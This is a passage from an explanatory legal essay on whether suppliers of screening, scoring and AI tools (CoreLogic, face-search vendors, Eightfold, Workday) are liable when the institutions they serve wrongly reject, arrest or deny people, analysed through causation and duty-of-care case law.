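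Arroyo settled with WinnResidential, then sued CoreLogic together with the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group. They argued that rejecting people over criminal records had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants, meaning it harmed them disproportionately whether or not anyone intended it. After a ten-day trial without a jury, the judge ruled in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic.

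In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), three Second Circuit judges disagreed with that reasoning on appeal but still ruled for CoreLogic. The Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race or national origin, and it does not exclude any type of defendant. Courts have accepted that banks, estate agents and local governments can violate it. Arroyo still had to prove that CoreLogic proximately caused the refusal, and the judges held that she had not.

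They relied on how much WinnResidential controlled. It chose which offences mattered and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It decided which employees could open the full record, what the report and any rejection letter would say, and whether to look further before deciding. In its default message, CoreLogic told the landlord to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and to follow its own screening policies. WinnResidential kept that message, but its leasing agent did not act on it. WinnResidential had therefore made several decisions of its own between CoreLogic supplying the tool and the applicant being refused.

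### Four arguments that failed

Arroyo argued that she only had to show that CrimSAFE made housing "more difficult to obtain". The judges replied that countless things make housing harder to get, and that the Act covers only harm at the first step. After CoreLogic supplied the platform, the landlord made a series of choices.

She also argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discrimination by leaving out old convictions and charges that never led to a conviction. But federal law lets screening companies report convictions of any age and charges less than seven years old. The judges thought that blaming CoreLogic for failing to withhold lawful information that a landlord might misuse would extend liability far beyond the first step in the causal chain.

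Her complaint that CoreLogic hid the underlying records from leasing staff failed on the facts. New users received the full record by default, but WinnResidential had switched this off because its executives worried that commissions on lettings would influence staff.

Finally, Arroyo relied on a theory from employment law that a biased person can be responsible for a decision someone else makes based on their report. The judges held that this theory did not apply because WinnResidential was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information, chosen according to WinnResidential's own policies.

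The third answer is the most persuasive. If a supplier gives an institution the means to check and the institution turns them off, the supplier has a strong case that the institution is responsible for the decision. That case would be weaker if the supplier had encouraged the change, as the plaintiffs said CoreLogic had.

### The case for holding CoreLogic liable

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023) describes CrimSAFE as doing much of the landlord's work. CoreLogic also sold a cheaper product, CrimCHECK, which only passed on an applicant's records. Landlords paid extra for CrimSAFE because it interpreted those records. CoreLogic created the crime categories, assigned each record to one, and chose which date to use when calculating the record's age. Landlords could pick from these options but not change them.

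The lawyers also relied on how CoreLogic sold the product. CoreLogic promised in its marketing to free staff from interpreting criminal records. In August 2015, less than nine months before Mikhail's application, it told WinnResidential that CrimSAFE delivered "an accept/decline leasing decision" to staff. CoreLogic also noted that WinnResidential used the option to hide full reports from site managers. CrimSAFE could also send rejection letters automatically. CoreLogic later removed words such as "decline" from its materials, but the lawyers argued that the product had not materially changed, because a report that records were found still meant that the applicant had failed the landlord's test.

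They compared CoreLogic to a property manager who turns away Black tenants on the owner's orders. Courts have long held such managers liable for their own part, even though the owner set the policy. The comparison answers the objection that WinnResidential wrote the criteria, but it is imperfect because the manager personally refuses the tenant, whereas CoreLogic told a leasing agent that a record existed and the agent refused the applicant.

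The federal government supported the plaintiffs on this issue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023 although the government was not a party to the case, compared screening companies to home insurers. In 1992 another federal appeals court held that an insurer can make housing unavailable, because a buyer without insurance cannot get a loan and without a loan cannot buy the house. The Act still applied to the insurer even though lenders were free to drop their insurance requirement. Many landlords now treat a clean screening report as a similar requirement.

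The U.S. Department of Justice argued that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant but should not settle the case. The department wanted the trial judge to examine how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations, how other landlords used them and how CoreLogic marketed them. It also asked the judge to look at design choices. For example, CoreLogic had put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord who wanted to exclude vandals had to exclude those drivers too.

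The government's approach is a better way to find out whether a supplier influenced decisions than counting the settings a landlord could have changed. Bail judges often depart from the scores they see, and a landlord might do the same. But if WinnResidential had nearly always rejected people after an adverse report, its freedom to accept them would have made little difference. However, the approach would also expose any company with real influence over landlords to lawsuits, and courts would have to settle the limits of liability through expensive evidence about each company.

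### How much the CoreLogic ruling decides

The ruling concerned an accurate report. Pennsylvania had a pending charge against Mikhail Arroyo, and nobody claimed that CrimSAFE had confused him with another man. The alleged wrong was using such records at all, which was WinnResidential's policy. Hale, by contrast, complains that the vendor's output was wrong, an error the detective did not create and could not have avoided by changing a setting.

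Arroyo's claim was also under the Fair Housing Act rather than for negligence. The judges were interpreting how far Congress meant the Act to reach, and they did not decide whether a careless screening company could be liable under state law. A Connecticut court hearing a negligence case would start from that state's more generous rules on later carelessness.

The Second Circuit was also reviewing a trial, and it treats proximate cause as a question of fact, so it overturns a trial judge's finding only for clear error. Before the trial, the same judge had ruled that a reasonable person could find that CoreLogic caused the refusal. Another judge who heard different evidence about marketing and use might reach that conclusion and be upheld on appeal. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building*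 (2026) explains that the dispute was about legal causation, and that an ordinary person might still partly blame CoreLogic for what happened.

### When a judge approves a detective's request

The U.S. Supreme Court has been much less willing to let a later decision protect a police officer. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a Rhode Island state trooper read notes of a tapped phone call in which a man said he had been "token" in front of Jimmy Briggs and had "passed it to Louisa". The trooper concluded that the caller had smoked marijuana and handed it to Briggs's wife. A judge signed warrants for the couple, and police arrested them at home before six in the morning, but a grand jury declined to indict them. Justice Lewis Powell later pointed out that another call mentioned a different Louisa, so the trooper may have identified the wrong woman.

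When the couple sued, the trial judge ruled that the warrants broke the causal chain between the trooper's request and the arrests. The Supreme Court disagreed. Under the federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their rights, officials are responsible for the natural consequences of their actions, and an arrest is a natural consequence of requesting a warrant. The majority added that judges under pressure sometimes approve requests they should refuse. An officer who requests a warrant that no competent officer would have requested cannot avoid liability by "pointing to the greater incompetence of the magistrate".

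Under *Malley*, an officer is still immune from damages if competent colleagues could disagree about the request, even if the judge was wrong to approve it. Powell, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, would have given more weight to the judge's approval. He argued that police gather evidence and judges assess it, and that officers who fear being sued may stop bringing doubtful cases to a judge.

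In Hale's case, *Malley* means that the judge's signature does not end the detective's responsibility, particularly since the application never said how police had identified Hale. The case also offers an analogy for Hale's claim against the vendor. The vendor gave the detective a reason to act against Hale, roughly as the detective gave the judge one, and each time the recipient had more authority to act. The analogy is limited because officers swear to the truth of their applications and ask for a particular arrest, while the vendor returned a list of similar faces without requesting any action. The law behind *Malley* also applies mainly to government officials, so Hale would need a different claim against a private company.

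### A biased report that someone else adopts

The employment theory that failed for Arroyo comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, alleged that two supervisors who resented his military service made false complaints about him. A vice-president of human resources, who had no such bias, reviewed his file and fired him. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

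A lower court had ruled for the hospital because the vice-president did not rely blindly on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a decision-maker's use of judgement does not stop another person's earlier act from being a proximate cause. The decision-maker's judgement would be a superseding cause only if it had an independent origin and was not foreseeable. A biased report can therefore remain a cause after an independent investigation, unless the investigator finds the dismissal entirely justified without it.

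*Staub* is hard to reconcile with part of the CoreLogic ruling. The Second Circuit said the theory applies when the decision-maker acts as a mere conduit and does not exercise independent judgement. The vice-president who fired Staub did exercise some, yet Staub still won in the Supreme Court. Scalia cited *Hemi*, one of the main authorities for the first-step rule, and concluded that the vice-president's judgement did not automatically make the supervisors' bias too remote a cause. So even where a statute requires a direct link, a human decision does not always count as a step in the causal chain.

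The judges' other reason for rejecting the theory is stronger. Staub's supervisors put their own bias into the report, whereas the policy Arroyo objected to was the landlord's. A supplier whose tool marked down applicants of one race without the landlord's knowledge would be much more like those supervisors.

Such a supplier could still point to two differences from *Staub*. The ruling depended on the supervisors' intention to make Staub lose his job, which a careless developer doesn't have. The supervisors also worked for the hospital, and the question was whether the hospital had to pay for what its own staff did, so *Staub* does not establish that an outside company would have to pay.

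Scholars have questioned whether courts should use proximate cause in discrimination law. *Staub* was the first Supreme Court decision to use it there, according to *Tortifying Employment Discrimination* (2012). The article cites Sandra Sperino, a law professor who doubts that calling a statutory claim a kind of tort gives judges a meaningful basis for borrowing tort law's limits. If Sperino is right, Staub's victory and Arroyo's defeat are weak evidence of what Congress wanted.

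### A bail score that was not a "product"

On 5 April 2017, New Jersey police arrested Jules Black for illegally possessing a gun. A court released him the next day without requiring money bail. Three days after his release, he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score that researchers tested in Dane County. Her lawsuit blamed Black's release on his low score.

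June Rodgers argued that the score was defective because it left out warning signs such as possession of a firearm. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed her claim in June 2019, in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*. New Jersey's product liability law applies only to products. The judge held that the score was not a product because it was information and guidance, which the US Constitution protects as speech, and because the foundation did not distribute it commercially.

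The trial judge added that June Rodgers had not plausibly shown proximate cause. A bail judge must consider many things besides the score and is free to reject the recommendation. The trial judge thought this discretion creates an obstacle to proving causation "in every case". In March 2020, the Third Circuit agreed in *Rodgers v. Christie* that the score was not a product. It did not consider causation, so the causation ruling remains one trial judge's opinion.

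The case is also hard to generalise from. Both the judge's decision to release Black and Black's alleged decision to kill came between the foundation's actions and the death. Rodgers was not the person the score assessed, and the Dane County trial suggests that judges often make the same choice without a score. Even so, "in every case" goes too far. In *Malley* the Supreme Court refused to treat a judge's decision as automatically breaking the chain, although it was interpreting a different law. A vendor that sells face search to police could not rely on the foundation's non-commercial status, though it could still argue that a search result is information and not a product.

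### How English courts approach the question

English courts ask whether a later act was a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act that breaks the chain. They consider how foreseeable and how unreasonable the act was, and whether the first party had a duty to guard against it, but they have no fixed formula. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked when he went out, and a thief stole her jewellery. The decorator was liable because theft was the very risk he should have guarded against. This reasoning is close to the scope-of-risk test.

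An official's mistakes can break the chain if they are serious enough. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned his car in a tunnel. A police inspector forgot to close the tunnel and then sent two officers back through it against the traffic, where an oncoming car hit one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's negligence, not the driver's, was the legal cause of the officer's injuries. A vendor could cite this case if police ignored several obvious signs that a match was wrong.

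Two cases about false accusations are closer to Hale's. In *Davidson v Chief Constable of North Wales* (1994), police made an arrest after a store detective mistakenly reported a theft. The store detective was not liable for false imprisonment, because she had only given information and the officers had used their own judgement. But in *Martin v Watson* (1995), a woman was liable for malicious prosecution after she falsely told police that a neighbour had exposed himself to her. Only she could know whether it was true, so the police could not exercise any real discretion.

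The woman lied out of malice and a careless vendor has none, so Hale could not simply bring the same claim. The reasoning in *Martin* still helps him, because a decision's independence depends partly on whether the decision-maker could have discovered the mistake. Hale can therefore rely on the tool's hidden failure rate, although the unchecked alibi favours the vendor.

### Angela Lipps's arrest under both tests

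Angela Lipps has not sued Clearview or the West Fargo police, but the choice of test would affect them more than any other party. Under the scope-of-risk test, Clearview could be liable only if it had been careless. Nobody has shown that it was, and its tool may even have correctly identified the person pictured on the fake card.

Suppose, though, that Clearview had returned Lipps's name based on a weak resemblance, knowing that police often treated such results as identifications. That would be careless because officers might arrest a lookalike. The Fargo detective's inadequate check and the judge's approval of the warrant would be part of that risk, so neither would end Clearview's liability. Under the first-step rule, however, Clearview would probably win on the same facts, because West Fargo chose to pass on the name, the Fargo detective chose to seek a warrant and a judge chose to grant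 it. Proving that Clearview had expected all three decisions would not help Lipps.

West Fargo's responsibility also depends on which test a court applies. If its officers carelessly failed to say that they had searched the photograph on the card, the obvious danger was that Fargo's detectives would misunderstand the result, as they did. Under the scope-of-risk test, the detectives' mistake would therefore not break the chain between West Fargo's carelessness and the arrest, but under the first-step rule, Fargo's own investigation would.

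Neither test helps the detective much. The judge's decision came between the warrant request and the arrest, but under *Malley* the detective can't rely on that alone. Lipps would still have to overcome the detective's immunity by showing that no competent officer would have sought a warrant on the evidence he had. If he left out the source of the match, as she alleges, that would help her show this.

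A court using the scope-of-risk test would still have to decide how many of the 163 days to count. A false identification is serious because it can put the wrong person in jail, and losing a home while in jail is a predictable result. Any days that Tennessee held Lipps only because of the unrelated probation matter would not count, since she would have spent them in custody anyway. The weeks when Fargo police did not know she had arrived in the local jail are a harder question, but such delays are an ordinary risk of jailing the wrong person.

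## Does the supplier owe care to a person it never dealt with?

Even if the detective's choice did not break the causal chain, Hale's negligence claim against the face-search vendor would fail unless the vendor owed him a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm him. The vendor contracted with the police and never dealt with Hale. Courts have for decades decided similar disputes over job references, medical advice, drug tests and credit files, and have reached different conclusions.

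### Why courts hesitate

A driver owes a duty of care to every pedestrian nearby without having met any of them. Courts are more cautious about imposing a duty for pure economic loss, where carelessness costs someone only money, such as the wages from a job they did not get. Judges worry about unlimited liability, because a wrong statement can reach any number of readers.

English law made its main exception in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), where an advertising agency lost money after a bank carelessly vouched for a customer's finances. The bank was not liable because it had given a disclaimer, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it. That principle applies more easily to a police force that buys a bad match than to Hale, who never saw the result and so could not have relied on it.

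The supplier can also argue that a duty to outsiders would in effect rewrite its contract with the institution, which may have chosen a cheaper, less accurate product. But the assessed person had no say in that contract and bears much of the harm, so the institution may have too little reason to pay for accuracy.

Hale lost nine days of liberty as well as his wages, so his claim is not purely economic. Rejected job applicants and borrowers are in a weaker position.

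### A former employer's reference

The best English precedent for an assessed person is the House of Lords' decision in *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others* (1994). Spring sold insurance for a company that Guardian took over in July 1989, and the new chief executive soon dismissed him. He applied to another insurer, Scottish Amicable, which had to obtain references under industry rules. Guardian replied that a former superior considered him "a man of little or no integrity". Scottish Amicable and two other companies that received the same reference turned him down.

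The trial judge found that Spring had been incompetent, but not dishonest, in trying to sell a client an unsuitable policy. The employee who compiled the reference had accurately reported what colleagues told her, but those colleagues had carelessly made serious accusations without investigating them properly.

The Court of Appeal ruled that Spring could sue only for defamation or malicious falsehood (Magrath, 1993, *No damages for 'kiss of death' job reference*). Those claims were little use to him, because the law protects even a false reference unless the person giving it acted out of malice. The House of Lords reversed the ruling by four to one and held that Guardian had owed him a duty of care.

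Lord Goff based the duty on an employer's special knowledge of its former employee, according to LawProf's *Spring v Guardian Assurance [1994] 3 All ER 129*. Lord Lowry gave more weight to the harm, since a careless reference can ruin someone's working life. He dismissed the fear that employers would stop giving frank references as "a spectre conjured up by the defendants", in a passage the England and Wales Court of Appeal quoted in *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd* (2001). Lord Keith dissented, partly because Spring had not relied on the reference himself.

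Lord Lowry's reasoning helps people wrongly assessed by an AI tool more than Lord Goff's does. A company that ranks job applicants can harm them as much as a bad reference can, but it has never worked with them and may know only what is in their applications.

A later case shows that the supplier of a bad reference can be liable even if the new employer makes its own enquiries. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Ramesh s/o Krishnan v AXA Life Insurance Singapore Pte Ltd* (2016), AXA told Prudential in a reference that it had investigated 14 advisers in Ramesh's team, including Ramesh, but not that its investigation of him had been inconclusive and had led to no action. Prudential spent months seeking clarification from AXA and Ramesh. AXA disclosed the result of the investigation of Ramesh when Prudential asked, but apparently never explained how it had calculated the poor customer retention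 figures for his team. The court held that Ramesh did not get the job at Prudential because of AXA's carelessness. He lost a similar claim over another insurer.

AXA accepted that it owed Ramesh a duty, so the case is more useful on causation than on whether an AI supplier owes a duty. Prudential checked, as suppliers often tell institutions to do, but AXA had information that Prudential needed. A face-search vendor that withholds its error rates puts a careful detective in a similar position.

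### Advisers and credit agencies

English courts have been less willing to find a duty of care when the supplier had no earlier relationship with the assessed person. In 1998 the Court of Appeal ruled against a woman who had applied to be a cashier at Abbey National, a British bank. She had written on a medical questionnaire that she had missed just over a month of work because of sickle cell anaemia and a chest infection. A doctor advising the bank read her answers and predicted that she would be absent more than average, and the bank rejected her. According to O'Hanlon (1998), in *Doctor owed no duty of care to job applicant*, the court reasoned that the doctor owed the applicant no duty because the bank had retained the doctor to advise it.

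Like a CV-screening tool, the doctor read a form for an employer and predicted how the applicant would perform. The legal scholar Steve Hedley thought it would be odd for the duty to depend on whether the doctor and applicant had met, since the applicant might complain that the doctor should have insisted on meeting her. Lack of contact is a similarly poor excuse for a supplier if the complaint is that its tool judged applicants on too little information.

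Credit reference agencies keep files on people who never asked them to. In 2001 Keith Smeaton became subject to a bankruptcy order, which a court cancelled the next year. Equifax kept listing the order until 2006, when a bank refused to open an account for his company. Equifax argued that it had never dealt with him before then. According to Solicitors Journal's *Credit ratings agencies' duty of care*, the trial judge rejected that argument and held that Equifax owed him a duty of care because of the business it had chosen to run.

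The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2013. Pinsent Masons' *Credit reference agencies not obliged to ensure 'absolute' data accuracy* reports the court's reasoning that a duty to the general public could create unlimited liability, and that data protection law already set out when agencies had to pay for bad data. The judges also doubted that Equifax could have foreseen any loss, because a rejected borrower would learn about the file, correct it and ask the lender to reconsider.

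The last reason is weak, since a delayed loan can damage a business. It also applies only if people find out why they were rejected. An applicant who never learns that software ranked them low won't know to ask for a correction. Smeaton would probably have lost even if Equifax had owed him a duty, because the judges found that it had taken reasonable care. Equifax copied bankruptcy notices from the official gazette, which did not automatically publish cancellations, and corrected his file when he complained.

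### Drug-testing laboratories

US courts disagree about whether a laboratory owes care to the person whose sample it tests. Eric Landon was on probation in Orange County, New York, in 2007 when Kroll Laboratory Specialists reported that his saliva had tested positive for marijuana. A blood test he arranged the same day was negative, and so was a later urine test. He faced the threat of prison and says he also lost a job offer and a prospective marriage because of the result, according to Claims Journal's *New York Court Allows Negligence Claim on Drug Tester* (2013). Landon alleged that Kroll had set its threshold for a positive result too low and had not run a confirmation test.

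New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that Kroll owed a duty of care to the man whose sample it tested, although its contract was only with the county. The majority, quoted by New York Appellate Digest (2013), said that a false positive could change someone's life and that the laboratory was "in the best position to prevent false positive results". A lower appeals court had reasoned that liability would be limited because each sample came from an identifiable person, and that market pressure gave laboratories too little reason to avoid mistakes.

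According to ASIS International's *Legal Report February 2014* (2014), Judge Eugene Pigott objected that the ruling would let job applicants and many others sue laboratories. People who are assessed have reason to welcome that right, but suing is a slow remedy. The New York Appellate Division's decision in *Landon v. Kroll Lab. Specialists, Inc* (2023) came sixteen years after the test.

In *SmithKline Beecham v. Doe* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court held that a drug-testing laboratory had no duty to warn a job applicant or her prospective employer that eating poppy seeds can cause a positive result. Quaker Oats had offered the woman a job on condition that she passed a drug test, and withdrew the offer after SmithKline reported opiates in her urine. She said she had eaten poppy-seed muffins, and argued that SmithKline should have warned her or Quaker. The court feared that such a duty would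 lead to a duty to explain every innocent cause of a positive test.

New York and Texas disagree less than the outcomes of the two cases suggest. Landon complained that the laboratory got the test result wrong, whereas Doe complained that the laboratory failed to explain a result that was chemically correct. The Texas court did not decide whether a laboratory owes care in running the test itself, but a federal appeals court applying Texas law soon held that it owes none.

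A vendor that returns Hale's name because its software handles dark pictures badly resembles Kroll. If the software correctly finds that Hale looks like the thief, but the vendor doesn't warn that many other people do too, the vendor is closer to SmithKline. The missing warning still matters more here than it did in SmithKline. The drug test there showed that opiates were in the sample, even though they could have several explanations, but police can infer little about identity from a resemblance unless they know how often the tool picks the wrong person.

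### How credit-reporting law splits the duties

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives the people being assessed rights against both the supplier and the institution. It applies to companies that regularly collect or evaluate information about people, for payment, to supply reports on them. The reports must bear on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation, and help others decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or a home. The Act therefore covers tenant-screening companies such as CoreLogic as well as credit bureaus.

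The reporting company must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the company normally has 30 days to investigate. An institution that rejects someone because of a report must tell them so, name the company that supplied it, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Employers must also get the applicant's written permission before ordering a report and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

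This division gives each duty to the party better able to perform it. The employer knows whom it is about to reject, while the reporting company can correct the record before other employers see it. The employer's notice must state that the reporting company did not make the decision, but the reporting company is still responsible for its own procedures.

However, a reporting company that makes a mistake despite following reasonable procedures has not broken the accuracy rule. The Act also restricts negligence and defamation claims over these reports, generally requiring proof of malice or an intent to injure. People whose rights a company deliberately disregarded can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss. The Act would probably not help Hale, because the police used the face search to investigate a crime, not to decide whether he qualified for a job or a loan.

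### A lender must give reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires US lenders to notify applicants of their decision, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

The duty to give reasons has no exception for AI. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders could not avoid the duty by saying a model was too complicated to explain. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on that guidance. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, including liability for disparate impact, but not this duty.

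The developer of the lender's model owes the applicant nothing under this rule. The rule can still influence the developer, because a lender that must explain its refusals has a good reason to buy only models it can explain. Accurate reasons also help people find errors. Someone in Smeaton's position would know what to dispute if the lender gave "bankruptcy" as its reason, but would learn almost nothing from "insufficient score".

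### When a false report reaches someone else

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which flagged his name as a possible match for people on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

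Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages in federal court for inaccurate files. The court compared the harm to defamation, in which a false statement damages someone's reputation once another person receives it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the files TransUnion had not sent to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

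This comparison partly answers the argument that only the institution's decision causes harm. The 1,853 people did not each have to prove that a business had turned them away. TransUnion also argued that it had called them only potential matches, but the majority thought being labelled a potential terrorist was harmful enough. Face-search vendors also describe their results as possible matches. The ruling would not by itself give Hale a claim against a vendor, because the court was deciding who could sue in federal court, not who owes a duty of care.

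Defamation law does not require a duty of care, so it is an obvious choice for people like Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's search summary falsely described as a sex offender. But a low ranking from a hiring tool contains no clear factual claim that an applicant could prove false.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

Job applicants are testing whether credit-reporting law covers such rankings. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose platform helps large employers assess applicants. Eightfold scores applicants with its own large language model, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that this "Match Score" is a consumer report (ZwillGen, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA*, 2026). If they are right, Eightfold would have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act's rules on accuracy and disputes, and employers would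 have to show applicants their reports before rejecting them.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled information on them, including social media profiles, location data and online activity, without the required disclosures or any way to correct mistakes. They do not need to prove that the scores were biased or cost them a job. Legal Reader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes a New York Times interview in which Kistler said she got no feedback and so "can't address the issue". Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

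That disagreement could decide the case. In 2015 a federal judge in California dismissed a credit-reporting claim against LinkedIn over a tool that helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant. Employers could run these searches without the applicant knowing (Mintz, 2015). The judge reasoned that members had given LinkedIn the information themselves to share. Eightfold can make a similar argument if it scores only what applicants submit. The argument is much weaker if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere. The Act also covers companies that evaluate information, as well as those that collect it.

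In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that supported treating some algorithmic scores of workers as consumer reports, but withdrew it in May 2025. Eightfold moved the lawsuit from state to federal court in March 2026. The two sides were still arguing over the complaint in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). On 1 October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the plaintiffs' theory as undecided.

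### A developer that did not know about the assessment

These precedents are harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The closest is probably the New York Appellate Division's *Braverman v Bendiner & Schlesinger, Inc* (2014), in which two women supervised by drug treatment courts objected to how the courts had used their test results. A treatment centre had sent their saliva to a laboratory for clinical testing, which helps staff plan treatment. Forensic testing, which is meant for court, also requires secure storage and a record of everyone who handles the sample. The centre passed the positive results to the courts. Laurie Braverman waited about five more months to get her children back, and Cindy Lohmeyer spent about five months in jail.

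They accepted that the laboratory had done the clinical tests properly but argued that it should have marked the results as unsuitable for court. Three of the five judges held that it had no duty to do so, even though it could foresee that the results would reach courts. The majority pointed out that the results were not false, and that lawyers and judges were there to keep unsuitable evidence out.

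The other two judges thought the laboratory did owe that duty and had breached it. A label would have cost almost nothing, and the laboratory's director had testified in the county's courts about saliva tests. They still ruled for the laboratory because, in their view, the women's lawyers broke the causal chain by not objecting, as did the judges in their cases by relying on the results. The majority replied that a duty to warn would be "illusory" if the mistakes it was meant to prevent also ended the laboratory's liability.

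Suppose a letting agent pastes twenty rental applications into a general-purpose assistant and asks it to pick the safest tenants. Unlike Spring's former employer, the developer has no special knowledge of the people being assessed. It also doesn't know that any given request will affect someone's home, whereas Kroll knew each sample came from a person awaiting a result. The developer is unlikely to count as a reporting company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because it does not collect or evaluate information in order to supply reports on people. If the developer had no reason to expect this use, a rejected applicant probably could not show that it owed them a duty of care.

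*Braverman* protects that developer less if the assistant invents a criminal conviction for an applicant. The laboratory's results in that case were accurate, while an invented conviction is closer to the false positive in Landon's case. The rejected applicant also has no lawyer or judge to check the letting agent's evidence.

A developer can also know that customers use its assistant to choose tenants without knowing about any particular choice. Kroll owed Landon care because it knew what its customers did with test results, and it did not need to know anything about his life. A developer has similar knowledge if it sells its assistant to letting agents for screening applicants, or sees from its own records that they regularly use it that way. That developer would find it much harder to argue that it owed the applicants nothing merely because it never knew their names.

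## When is the supplier treated as a decision-maker itself?

The duty-of-care cases treat the supplier as informing someone else's decision, but some people harmed by such decisions argue that the supplier helped make them. They say that a company whose software chooses which applicants a recruiter sees is itself responsible for that choice, whatever the recruiter does afterwards. A federal judge in California has let this argument proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software, and the EU's highest court has accepted a similar argument about credit scores.

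### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and he says he was rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts two of his examples. He applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of his existing contract work.

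In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleged that its software learned from employers' existing staff and so reproduced their biases, which Workday denies. A system can do this without being given anyone's race or age. Mobley's CV, for example, lists Morehouse, which suggests his race, and a 1995 graduation date, which suggests his age. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* summarises the plaintiffs' claim that bias can also enter through the choice of data and the definition of a candidate who "fits".

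Mobley claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which does not require intent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

### The employer's agent

The federal laws Mobley relies on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Lin thought that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview were plainly such jobs.

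Judge Lin did not think it mattered that software did the work. In an older case, an outside administrator was liable for calculating pensions in a way that paid men more than women. Lin pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents. That court wanted to protect people with limited resources, and it expected employers to control their own supervisors. Lin replied that Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and that its customers allegedly do not have the same tight control over its tools.

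Lin's best argument comes from a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer at the hearing, in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it. The cat's paw theory can make an employer liable for bias that its own supervisor put into a report, but the agency theory lets the applicant sue an outside company that introduced the bias.

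Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. The quick rejections may have an innocent explanation. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that the software might have applied only an employer's own minimum requirements, such as a licence or a degree. In that case the employer made the decision in advance and the software carried it out.

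### What separates a participant from a spreadsheet

An employer could list applicants in a spreadsheet, sort them by date of birth and refuse to interview anyone over forty. Lin held that the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the employer had not delegated any decision to it. Workday's software was allegedly different because it recommended some candidates and rejected others using more than the employer's criteria.

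This distinction determined who could join the lawsuit. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged forty or over to join his age discrimination claim. They must have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and then either rejected them automatically or sent the result to the employer. People screened out only by criteria the employer chose do not qualify.

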